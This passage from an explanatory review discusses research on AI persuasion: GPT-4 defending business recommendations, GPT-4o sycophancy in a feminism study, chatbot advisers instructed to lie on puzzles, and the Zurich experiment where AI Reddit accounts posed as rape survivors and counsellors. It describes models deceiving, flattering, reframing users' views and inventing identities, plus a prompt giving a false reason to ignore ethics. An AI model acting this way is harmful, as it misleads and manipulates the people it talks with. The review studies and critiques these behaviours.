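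Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning technology, raises the related objection that models imitate how people respond when told to "validate" an answer, and people defend themselves. On this view, GPT-4 was doing what the consultants had asked. The objection is strong for requests such as "Why did you choose menswear?", which invite a justification. It is weaker when a consultant points out a specific error, as Jonas did, because an honest defence would have to address the error.

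Downes also doubts that the business case had a correct answer. In the wider experiment, BCG consultants and GPT-4 each judged whether answers to the hard task were correct, and they agreed more than 95% of the time. That shows the marking was consistent, but a second answer could still have been defensible. If the consultants using the model were challenging a reasonable recommendation, some of its apparent stubbornness would have been justified.

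Lifshitz attributes the behaviour to a design meant for "adoption and stickiness", in which the model anchors on the first exchange, affirms the user and persuades harder when challenged. Conversation logs cannot show what OpenAI intended. Having a recommendation earlier in the conversation may be enough to make defending it the model's most likely continuation.

The model was also OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, which is much less capable than the systems consultants use now. Current models may defend their answers less, or more skilfully. The study supports a narrower conclusion than Lifshitz's: asking the same model in the same chat whether it is right is a weak way to check its answer.

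### Models that give way

In *Persuade AIs*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker recalls that repeating misinformation was enough to mislead GPT-3.5 on simple questions. The problem seems to have persisted after GPT-3.5. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* describes research on seven models that found weaknesses a single question might not reveal.

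*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI withdrew an update to its widely used GPT-4o model in April 2025 after finding it "noticeably more sycophantic". The updated model tended to validate users' doubts and fuel their anger.

These results can be compatible with the BCG study because users challenged the models differently. A user who insists on a particular wrong answer gives the model an answer to adopt, while a consultant who asks GPT-4 to justify a recommendation does not. This explanation is untested, and it would not cover consultants who proposed their own alternative.

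A reply can also sound like a concession while keeping the same recommendation. GPT-4 told one consultant, "You are correct in your assessment", and the researchers counted the remark as part of its effort to persuade. Someone who coded only the tone would record that the model had yielded, even if its recommendation had not changed.

Measuring only how often a model gives way is a poor test of how well it handles objections. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, half of them wrong, and users object to all 100. If it always gives way, it corrects its 50 wrong answers but abandons its 50 right ones, and if it never gives way, it keeps all 100. Either way it ends with 50 right answers, the same number it started with. A good test would therefore mix sound and unsound objections and count how often the model changes its answer in response to each. Repeating the BCG task in this form with current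 models would settle much of the disagreement.

Until then, users learn little from whether a model keeps or drops its answer. Walsh reports that the researchers advise users to check facts outside the chat and to ask for neutral, academic replies instead of confident ones. For organisations, they recommend separate AI "judges" that criticise a model's output. A judge has no earlier recommendation of its own to defend, but it could make the same errors as the first model, especially if both were trained on similar text.

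### A spoken argument about feminism

Frantzi and colleagues studied how a model handles disagreement when it has been given a position but no instruction to persuade. They asked 616 British adults to rate feminism on a scale from "not gone far enough" (0) to "gone too far" (10), and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups then discussed the question aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, and either side could interrupt. The control group recorded their own views and heard no reply.

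GPT-4o had no assigned position for one group. For the other two, it was instructed to support one of the two answers and maintain that stance "if tenable". The table shows how opinions moved, and negative numbers mean a move towards "not far enough". The last column estimates the effect for someone who started at the midpoint.

| Group | People | Average change | Effect compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
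| Control, no AI | 164 | −0.22 | |
| No assigned position | 164 | −0.54 | −0.37 |
| Assigned "not far enough" | 151 | −1.13 | −0.96 |
| Assigned "too far" | 137 | +0.18 | +0.38 |

An effect of 0.96 on this scale is roughly ten points out of 100, similar to the effect of models told to be persuasive in the British political experiments. The comparison is loose because the topics and scales differ. GPT-4o moved people towards "not far enough" even when it had no assigned position.

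People who disagreed with the "not far enough" model moved further than those who already agreed. The estimated effect was −1.71 points for someone who started at 8 and −0.21 for someone who started at 2. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded people with extreme opinions, so limited room on the scale does not fully explain it.

Frantzi and colleagues then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, look for six techniques in the 452 transcripts.

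| Technique | What GPT-4o did | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Praised the user's insight in enthusiastic terms | 94% to 99% of conversations in every group |
| Reframing | Changed the meaning, frame or supposed cause of the user's point | 98% |
| Evidence | Introduced facts or examples the user had not mentioned | 98% when arguing "not far enough", 88% for "too far", 73% with no position |
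| Questions | Asked questions that took a premise for granted | More common for "too far" than for "not far enough" |
| Hedging | Made its point in cautious or humble language | 89% for "too far", 56% to 66% in the other groups |
| Pivoting | Avoided the user's argument by moving to a related topic | 55% for "too far", 21% to 27% in the other groups |

GPT-4o handled objections very differently depending on which side it argued. When arguing "not far enough", it addressed the reasons given by 83% of users who disagreed with it. When arguing "too far", it addressed the reasons given by only 24.5% of users who disagreed, compared with 92% of those who agreed. GPT-4 had apparently responded to the consultants' objections with large amounts of data, but GPT-4o mostly avoided addressing objections to its "too far" argument.

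The researchers suspect that training left GPT-4o inclined towards one side, and that it argues better for positions it already leans towards. If so, an assistant could make some opinions look stronger than others because its training favoured them. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments for "too far". The words "if tenable" in the instructions may also have contributed, since they allowed GPT-4o to soften a stance it could not defend. Some of the hedging may therefore have been reasonable.

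The experiment was also limited to one topic and one model, since retired, and it measured opinions only straight after the conversation. About 29% of those who passed the first attention check are missing from the analysis. Losses did not differ clearly between groups, and many of those who left never opened the voice app, but the p-value of 0.064 is close enough to the usual 0.05 threshold to leave some doubt. Participants might also react differently to a text chat, where they could reread a reply before answering.

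### Feeling persuaded and changing one's mind

Frantzi and colleagues counted a conversation as sycophantic if it showed at least two signs of putting rapport ahead of a real challenge. One sign was praising the user excessively five or more times. Another was consistently softening disagreements or dropping them when the user resisted. A conversation could therefore count as sycophantic even if the model argued against the user. By this measure, 98% of conversations with no assigned position were sycophantic, as were 87% of those with an assigned position.

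People in sycophantic conversations reported a much better experience than people in other conversations. On scales from 0 to 10, they rated the AI's arguments 2.65 points closer to their own beliefs, their feelings afterwards 1.9 points more positive and the conversation 1.7 points more persuasive. Their opinions did not move reliably more or less than other people's. The estimated difference was 0.05 points, with a plausible range of about half a point in either direction.

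GPT-4o stayed friendly even when its arguments were weaker, which the researchers call a "conversational poker face". People found it about as persuasive whichever side it took, although arguing "not far enough" had more than twice the effect of arguing "too far". Someone who relies on feeling persuaded to know when to resist would often be misled. Only 80 of the 452 people who spoke to GPT-4o said it had opposed their view, although 288 had talked to a version with an assigned position. Many of those 288 will have agreed with it from the start, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference.

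The result for opinion change is uncertain because it relies on a comparison with only about 40 non-sycophantic conversations. The plausible range also includes effects as large as the 0.37 points that GPT-4o achieved with no assigned position.

Another limitation is that the test, as reported, measures whether sycophancy pushed opinions towards one end of the scale. If flattery made both versions of GPT-4o more convincing, it would push people towards "not far enough" in one group and "too far" in the other, and the two effects could largely cancel out. A better test would measure movement towards the position the model was defending.

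The AI coder adds further uncertainty. To check it, the lead researcher coded 19 transcripts by hand and marked 18 of them as sycophantic. The AI coder agreed on 18 of the 19, but a coder that marked every transcript as sycophantic would have done the same. The AI coder did identify the one conversation that the researcher thought was not sycophantic, which is encouraging, but a single case is very little evidence.

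The researchers also did not assign sycophancy at random. GPT-4o may have praised people more when the conversation was already going well, which would produce the same link with good feelings. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* also found that flattery was associated with successful persuasion, which fits poorly with this finding. An experiment could address both problems by giving all participants the same arguments and praising only half of the participants. For now, the safest conclusion is that people enjoy sycophantic conversations more, but the effect of sycophancy on their opinions is unclear.

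### Handing back a changed version of the user's view

Reframing and pivoting can make it hard for a user to notice that there is anything to resist. In another invented conversation, Mira tells a voice assistant that feminism has gone too far, because her firm promoted a less experienced colleague to meet a quota. The assistant has instructions to support the view that it has not gone far enough.

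The assistant might reply that it sees the quota differently, as a sign that ordinary promotions had been unfair to women. This openly reframes Mira's example, so she can tell which opinion is hers and which is the assistant's, and she can answer that the old promotions were fair.

Suppose the chatbot instead calls her point brilliant and says she is really describing a workplace that still fails to reward merit, which is why feminism has further to go. This reply uses her concern about merit to support the opposite conclusion. It also presents that conclusion as hers, which misrepresents her view, as the other chatbot did when it said she had ruled out changing her evening routine. The praise makes the switch harder to notice, because people rarely argue with someone who seems to agree with them.

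Reframing becomes misrepresentation when a model attributes the new version to the user and the user would not accept it as a summary of what they meant. A model that honestly misunderstands Mira still misrepresents her view, although a sincere misunderstanding should end once she corrects it.

An assistant can pivot to another subject without saying anything false. For example, it could respond to a user's complaint about a quota by talking about unpaid childcare, which is a real issue but doesn't address her complaint. If it later said that they had dealt with the quota, or that she had conceded the point, it would misrepresent the conversation.

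Such statements are harder to judge in a long conversation. If Mira comes to agree that promotions were unfair to women, the assistant can accurately say that this is her view, even if she reached it through an earlier distortion. A reader who saw only the last few minutes would find nothing wrong. If the conversation is spoken, Mira also cannot scroll up to compare the summary with her own words.

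The 98% figure for reframing also includes cases in which GPT-4o turned informal language into a more formal or academic concept, which may be a fair paraphrase, so it doesn't measure how often the model distorted users' claims. In 13 of the 19 transcripts that the lead researcher coded by hand, reframing mainly strengthened the user's claim. This can still distort the claim if it turns a mild complaint into a conviction.

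To find the real rate, researchers would have to show people the assistant's summaries of their views and ask whether they recognised those views as their own. Mira could do something similar during the conversation by restating her view in one sentence and asking the assistant to answer that sentence. If it changes the subject again, she at least knows that it still hasn't answered her point.

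## Advisers that were always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether people who repeatedly ask the same chatbot for advice learn from its mistakes. In each of four experiments, participants discussed five puzzles with one adviser. People who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to distrust a bad adviser. Among people who did not see the answers, an adviser that had always been wrong was about as persuasive as one that had always been right.

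### Five conversations with one adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. The researchers had chosen questions that people often get wrong. In a trial run, 90 students answered 47% of them correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

Participants then discussed five of the questions by text with "an advisor", spending up to five minutes on each. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer, build rapport and lie if lying helped. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct.

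The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer in all four, in two or in none. In every group, it agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice, so participants couldn't judge it by how often it took their side. In the fifth conversation, it disagreed with every participant.

Suppose Mira takes part in the third experiment and gets the adviser that is always wrong. The questions below come from the study, but her answers are invented.

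| Conversation | Mira's original answer | What the adviser argues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sinks drain in opposite directions in the two hemispheres (wrong) | She is right |
| 2 | Most people live in the northern hemisphere (right) | Most live in the southern |
| 3 | A helium balloon moves backwards when a car accelerates (wrong) | She is right |
| 4 | 0.999… equals 1 (right) | It does not |
| 5 | The jar is half full on day 9 (right) | It is half full on day 5 |

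The last question is about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. Mira is right, because one more doubling after day 9 fills the jar. On day 5 the jar is only 1/32 full.

If Mira is in a group that gets feedback, she sees the correct answer after each conversation. By the fifth conversation, she knows that the adviser has been wrong four times and that two of her surest answers were wrong. Without feedback, she goes straight to the next question, but she may still be suspicious because the adviser has twice contradicted something she was sure of.

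### With and without the answers

The table shows how often people switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. The third experiment had no adviser that was right half the time.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser right four times | Right twice | Wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One they were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
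| 3 (106 students) | Their surest correct answer | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | Their surest correct answer | No | 38% | | 48% |

The third experiment gives the clearest comparison because the researchers randomly assigned both the adviser's record and the feedback. It was also the hardest for the adviser, which had to talk people out of a correct answer they had given with 95% confidence on average. Without feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong still succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the other adviser, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

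People who followed the adviser with the perfect record made a reasonable choice, but this was the first time it had been wrong. Similarly, in the first experiment, the adviser's fifth answer was wrong for about half the participants. After four correct answers, it talked 23 of 24 people into a false one. A dishonest operator could exploit this by having a chatbot tell the truth when users can check its answers and lie when they can't.

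Some people in the first two experiments would have changed their answer without any persuasion, because they were close to guessing. Jones and colleagues estimated how many:

chance of switching = (1 − confidence) / 2

Someone who is 20% confident would switch 40% of the time. A rate of 61% is high even against that baseline, given that the adviser had just been wrong four times in a row. Most participants took its advice even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

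Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is "lost rather than gained". The first part is well supported. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any track record.

In the third experiment, the adviser that was always right persuaded 67% of people who got feedback and 38% of those who did not. With around 50 people in each group, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so seeing the adviser proved right probably made people trust it more. But the feedback also showed people that they had been wrong about things they were sure of, which may have made them more willing to defer to it.

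### Why talking did not expose the bluff

A user who has only the conversation to go on must find a flaw in what the adviser writes to catch a bluff, but people usually ask for advice about things they don't know well. Asking for an explanation may only lead the adviser to make up more claims. When the models argued for a wrong answer, they made false statements in 94% of conversations.

People caught some errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, even without feedback, they sided with the adviser in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But people who had resisted its wrong answers did not become more sceptical of it by the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Mira, for example, might stand by her answer about the hemispheres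 and still trust the adviser about sourdough.

The advisers sometimes abandoned the wrong answer they had to defend. GPT-4.5 did so in 54% of conversations when it had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5. Across all questions, models that abandoned their answer won only 8% of disagreements, compared with 71% for those that did not.

This protection may be disappearing. GPT-5 never gave way in 702 conversations, whereas GPT-4.5 had given way in 4.6% of the conversations in which it defended a wrong answer. This comparison excludes the sourdough question, which the researchers dropped before testing GPT-5.

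Outside feedback helps because users can track how often the adviser is right, even on subjects they know nothing about, without having to find the flaws themselves. But they can't tell from this record why the adviser is wrong. Participants who had seen the adviser fail repeatedly thought it about as likely to be making mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to have instructions to mislead them (5.9). Someone who mistakes deliberate deception for error may keep consulting the adviser on other subjects.

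Feedback in the experiments was also immediate and always correct. If Mira takes magnesium for a month and sleeps better, she can't tell whether the tablets, the weather or a quieter month at work helped. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear. Checking the claim outside the chat, as MIT Sloan advises, is the nearest everyday substitute for the feedback in the experiments.

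### Hints and human advisers

In the third experiment, another 217 people got a hint instead of a conversation. The hint gave the AI assistant's answer, such as day 5, without any reasons. In the final round, 17% of these people switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The explanations therefore made a false answer much more convincing.

A good record also made people more likely to follow hints. With feedback, 25% of people followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. People may therefore have relied on the chatbot as they would on a reliable gauge, without forming a personal bond with it. The evidence is not decisive, because when the researchers measured changes in confidence instead of switches, the adviser's record mattered somewhat more in conversation.

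Conversation also helped people recognise the truth. In the earlier rounds without feedback, people sided with true hints in 25% of disagreements and with false ones in 32%, so they could not tell the two apart. Adding a conversation raised these rates by 56 percentage points for true answers and 16 for false ones.

For the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited American adults online and gave some of them the same advising task as GPT-5. About half the time, these advisers had to argue against their own original answer. Everyone they advised got feedback. Across all conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65%.

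A perfect record helped GPT-5 much more than it helped human advisers. In the fifth conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

This may be partly because the human advisers often explained correct answers badly. When arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One adviser wrote that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". Someone who reads that may give the adviser little credit for being right about the answer.

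The human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge of the puzzles, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Their results are therefore little evidence of how a physics teacher would do. When Hackenburg and colleagues coached expert debaters and limited a model to human speed and message length, the debaters and the model were equally persuasive.

### When the truth had an advantage

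To test whether true answers were easier to defend, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 disagreements in which the model's record could not be used to tell whether it was now right. The models won 81% of the disagreements in which they argued for a true answer and 71% of those in which they argued for a false one.

The researchers estimate that the advantage grew with people's confidence in their original answer, from about one percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 points at 90%. This was mainly because people who were confident and right were harder to persuade. People who were confident but wrong were still fairly easy to correct.

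That is encouraging, but feeling confident does not reliably mean a user is right. Participants were wrong in 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. This figure is probably high because the researchers chose questions that mislead people, but people also ask chatbots about subjects on which their intuitions are poor.

The models may also have contributed to the truth's advantage. They usually answer puzzles like these correctly, and they may argue better for a position they would have given anyway, as GPT-4o seemed to when it discussed feminism. If so, the advantage would shrink or reverse on subjects where a model has learned something false. The advantage also came partly from conversations in which the models gave way when they had to defend a falsehood. When the researchers removed those 12 conversations, it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

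Human advisers were also less persuasive when defending falsehoods. Those defending their original answer succeeded 56% of the time when it was true and 43% when it was false. When they had to argue against their original answer, the figures were 74% and 26%. People may find it hard to defend something they think is false, or they may not know any good arguments for it.

### Flattery and need for cognition

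The researchers had a model label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations, after checking its labels on a sample against those of two people. Models defending a wrong answer used less mathematics than those defending a right one, and more often began by acknowledging the other person's view, with phrases like "I get why you'd think that, but…". Acknowledgement and appeals to authority were each associated with failure to persuade, but neither link was clear once the researchers considered all the tactics together.

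The link between flattery and success was more robust. Models might simply praise people who are already being persuaded, so Jones and colleagues looked only at the model's first message and adjusted for what the participant had written before it. The odds of success were still 2.5 times as high when that message contained flattery. For someone with a 50% chance of being persuaded, that would raise the chance to about 71%.

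This is better evidence than a count over whole conversations, but the model still chose whom to flatter. GPT-5 was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, so flattery is evidently not essential to persuasion.

In the first three experiments, participants also completed a questionnaire on traits that might make them easier to persuade. The clearest result was for need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. People low in it agree with statements such as "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much". For each standard deviation increase in need for cognition, the adviser succeeded about four percentage points less often.

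That difference is small compared with the effect of feedback, which cut the always-wrong adviser's success by 27 points in the third experiment. People who said they had studied physics, logic or probability were no more resistant than others, although they answered more questions correctly at the start. Yeo and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who said they were familiar with a topic were harder to mislead about it. A background in physics may be too general to help with a particular puzzle about balloons.

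### Students and puzzles

The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at one American university, mostly women in their early twenties. The fourth experiment used a broader group of adults, with an average age of 37, but all of them got feedback. The finding that people fail to learn without feedback therefore comes only from the students.

Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and few people have strong feelings about questions such as whether Earth is smoother than a billiard ball. This may help explain why confidence shifted by as much as 48 points on a 100-point scale, several times more than political opinions did in the British experiments. The adviser also always disagreed with participants in the final conversation, which left more room for change. People might defer less and check more on questions about politics or their own money.

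All five conversations took place in one session, and each typically lasted little more than a minute. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year has had many more chances to notice errors, but also more time to form a habit of accepting its answers. The experiments cannot show which matters more. They also tested only models instructed to mislead, and a model that is wrong by accident may be less persistent.

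### Arguing less with an AI

In the fourth experiment, 94% of the people who talked to GPT-5 identified it as an AI. People openly disagreed in 29% of conversations with a model and 39% of those with a human, though this may be because GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 gave them less to disagree with. They opened with a question about half the time with a model and a third of the time with a human. With a human, they were more likely to start by stating their own view.

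Tomaino and Jung's experiments, published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, can separate the two explanations because a model wrote all the replies, whether people thought their partner was a human or an AI. Those who thought it was an AI used fewer words like "but" and "however" and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

In pilot studies, many people said that an AI could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was hard-coded. Tomaino proposes that people argue partly because they enjoy changing someone's mind. When they argue less, they become somewhat easier to persuade, because each time they argue back they have to think of another reason for their view, which strengthens it.

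Further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or asked them to persuade their partner, participants argued more and the AI lost some of its persuasive advantage. The advantage also disappeared when people read a message they could not reply to. Tomaino's account does not give the size of these effects, so it is unclear how much they would matter in everyday use.

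Boissin and colleagues found no such difference in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, whose participants held conspiracy theories or other doubtful beliefs. GPT-4o argued against each belief for two rounds, according to Dolan (2025) in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*. Boissin's team told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Under either description, confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points and confidence in the other beliefs fell by about 6.

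The descriptions may have been too weak to reveal a difference. Only 45% of those told about an expert later described their partner as human. If believing the partner was human changed the effect by four points, and everyone else reacted as they would to an AI, the groups would differ by only 1.8 points on average (0.45 × 4), which would be easy to miss. Dolan reports that people who thought they had talked to a human showed similar changes, but the researchers could not randomly assign what people believed.

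The choice of human partner may matter more. Tomaino compared an AI with another participant, whose opinion on morning exercise might well change. An expert correcting a false belief probably seems about as hard to persuade as an AI. If so, Tomaino's explanation implies that people would argue equally little with both. Boissin and colleagues' analysis of the messages fits this, because people who thought their partner was an AI wrote in slightly simpler language but did not argue significantly differently.

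The topic could also explain the results. In *Just the facts*, conspiracy beliefs fell only when the model supplied counterevidence, and a participant's own reasons may not count for much against a document they have never seen. There is less evidence to settle when someone should exercise, and their own reasons matter more. An experiment could test these explanations by describing the debunking model as a fellow participant and measuring how much people argue back.

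Other studies do not settle the matter. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), 200 people discussed public policy in Hebrew and changed their views about as much with AI partners as with human ones, but the two kinds of partner may also have written different things. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes research by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to an opposing message if they thought an AI had written it. They saw the AI as better informed and less biased. This would give AI an advantage even without a conversation, where Tomaino found none, although people can be receptive to a message without being persuaded by it.

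The belief that an AI's position is fixed is at least partly wrong. When GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 defended false answers in Jones and colleagues' experiments, they abandoned those answers in 11% of conversations with people who initially disagreed, and in 2.6% with people who initially agreed. Arguing back can therefore expose a bad answer as well as strengthen the user's resolve. But it also strengthens the resolve of users who are wrong, so someone who believes that sinks drain in opposite directions in the two hemispheres may reject a correction after arguing against it.

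## Invented identities on Reddit and in a security test

The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments knew that they were in a study and that their adviser might be wrong. Members of r/changemyview, a debate forum on Reddit, had no such warning when a team from the University of Zurich began posting there in November 2024. Over four months, the team posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that posed as people, some with invented histories of painful experiences.

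### What the accounts posted

Members of r/changemyview post an opinion they hold but accept may be flawed, and invite others to argue against it. The forum has 3.8 million users (Ho, 2025). If a comment changes someone's view, that person can reward it with a "delta", the mathematical symbol for change. The forum's rules forbid AI-generated comments.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes several of the comments. One account wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape in a discussion of sexual violence against men. Another wrote "as a Black man" that algorithms and media corporations had made Black Lives Matter go viral. A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have "seen firsthand" how setting men against women hurts the most vulnerable. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on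 Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) also mentions an account that posed as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse.

Some comments were tailored to the person who had started the discussion. A second model read that person's earlier posts and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The person could not object to the guesses or correct them because they did not know about them. The guesses seem to have added little, since comments written without them did nearly as well. Personalisation also made little difference in the British political experiments.

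The team told the forum's moderators that it had read every comment before posting to make sure none was harmful. Someone therefore approved a comment written in the voice of an invented rape survivor. It is unclear whether the team asked for invented life histories or the model came up with them. According to the news site iAfrica, the team's instructions also gave the model a made-up reason to disregard ethical concerns.

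### How persuasive the comments were

PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by deltas earned. How often the AI comments succeeded therefore depends on how often human comments do. If, for example, 3% of human comments earn a delta, 9% to 18% of the AI comments would earn one, so at least 82% would still fail.

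Outsiders can check little of this because a preliminary write-up was public for only a few days and the university has said the results will not be published.

A delta is also a looser measure than a belief shift, because the person who awards it does not rate their opinion before and after, and nobody asks again a month later. A commenter on Retraction Watch suspected that members award deltas for arguments they find compelling without really changing their minds. That would inflate the success rates of human and AI comments alike, so it does not explain the gap between them. But it makes the rates a poor guide to how people would respond elsewhere, especially since everyone who posts on the forum has already agreed to hear the other side.

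The gap may partly reflect who the human commenters were. They chose which posts to answer, and many presumably wrote a line or two quickly. The team adjusted for how soon each comment appeared after the post and found similar results across topics, but neither step accounts for differences in the commenters' skill or interest in winning. In the British experiments, the models had almost three times the effect of ordinary online workers but only about one and a half times that of champion debaters.

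Other people's bots may have written some of the "human" comments and some of the posts those comments answered. The moderators learned of the Zurich accounts only because the team told them, so they could have missed other bots. One commenter on Retraction Watch put the share of bots on Reddit at 95%, without evidence. A much smaller share could still distort the comparison, because crude bots would lower the measured human success rate and good ones would raise it.

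Even if the rates are right, they do not show that the false identities persuaded anyone. The team compared AI comments with human ones, so it could not separate the effect of an invented history from that of a clear, well-organised argument.

### Why an invented life is hard to dispute

There are still good reasons to expect such stories to weaken resistance. Suppose Mira posts that the government should not limit night shifts, and a stranger replies that his brother died after falling asleep at the wheel following his third night shift in a row. She could search for the Copenhagen trial that a chatbot cited and find no record of it, but she cannot look up the brother of someone who posts under a made-up username. If she asks for proof and the story is true, she will have been cruel to a grieving man in public.

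Fransen and colleagues distinguish between contesting a message, its source and its tactics. She was not there, so she cannot dispute the story itself. She could doubt a statistic without insulting anyone, but to challenge the source she would have to call a bereaved man a liar, and to challenge the tactic she would have to accuse him of exploiting his brother's death.

Mira's one fair reply is to accept the story and point out that a single death cannot settle what the law should be. The supposed shelter worker's comment leaves less room for this reply because it claims to draw on many cases. Mira would have to argue with someone who has apparently seen far more of the problem than she has.

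An invented identity can also make an argument seem more sincere. People often discount a speaker who has something to gain, so criticism of Black Lives Matter may carry more weight when it seems to come from a Black man. Invented identities also misrepresent other people's perspectives, since someone who reads several such comments may conclude that more Black men hold this opinion than really do.

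Wardle and colleagues cite a long line of research in which speakers are more persuasive when listeners see them as expert, trustworthy, and part of their own group. An invented biography can create all three impressions. Its effect in AI comments still needs a direct test, in which consenting participants all read the same argument but only half see a personal history attached.

An AI label, which some laws now require in some settings, would have shown that these stories were false, because a model has no brother and has never worked in a shelter. DebunkBot's users knew they were talking to an AI, and one dismissed it as an AI that "can't distinguish nuance". That user may have judged its evidence unfairly, but could choose to discount it because it came from an AI, a choice that the people who argued with the Zurich accounts did not have.

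Experiments on perceived identity have had mixed results, so a label might not have made members argue harder. But those experiments mostly used arguments whose strength didn't depend on who made them. Readers can't judge an argument from personal experience without knowing who is making it.

Another Retraction Watch commenter objected that everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym, so it makes no difference who wrote the words. People do lie about themselves online, but a model can invent hundreds of false lives and fit each one to the reader, with much less effort than a person writing them by hand.

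### The argument over consent

The moderators told members about the experiment in April 2025. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes them calling it "psychological manipulation". They complained to the university and asked it to block publication. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the accounts had also broken Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation.

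The moderators objected that the Zurich team had not asked first and had manipulated people instead of observing them. They were open to research and had helped with earlier studies. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on members. However, the Zurich team wanted to know how members would respond to an AI in a live discussion, which a downloaded copy cannot show.

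The team apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that revealing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. It also called the setting ethical, because members ask for arguments against their own views.

That last point applies to only part of what the team did. People who post an opinion on the forum invite arguments, but they do not invite false testimony or guesses about their ethnicity. The argument for secrecy also applies to only part of it. Studying how people respond to an AI they take for a human requires hiding the AI, but it does not require inventing a rape, since a model can argue about sexual violence without claiming to have suffered it.

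The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It told the moderators that it could not block publication, and that doing so would be disproportionate because the project "yields important insights" and the risks, including trauma, were minimal. But soon afterwards, 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the university was investigating how the team had conducted the research and had said the results would not be published. Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical".

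Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the claim that the risk was low, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" and cited members' reactions as evidence of harm. Angry comments are a rough measure of harm, but the university, in its reply as the moderators quoted it, gave no evidence that the risks were minimal.

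Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried that forum members may stop taking each other's arguments seriously if they can no longer trust that they are talking to people. This could hurt real survivors most, because members who did not suspect the invented survivor may now doubt the real ones.

Ethics rules sometimes let researchers withhold information when revealing it would ruin the study. Commenters on Retraction Watch disagreed about whether the experiment deserved such an exception. One thought the benefit to society might outweigh the lack of consent. Another replied that the team could have asked the moderators to decide on the members' behalf, and that expecting a refusal is no excuse for not asking. The second commenter also suggested asking members in general terms whether they would accept deceptive posts for research, without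 saying when the posts would appear.

Other studies of deceptive AI gave people more protection. Costello and colleagues warned participants beforehand that the information might be inaccurate, and had the false claims about conspiracy theories corrected before they left. Velez and colleagues hid their chatbot's instructions for eight weeks, but their participants were being paid to take part in research. Some Reddit members learned the truth only after about five months. Anyone who read the comments but missed the announcement may still believe the shelter worker was real.

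### Fake accounts that nobody asked for

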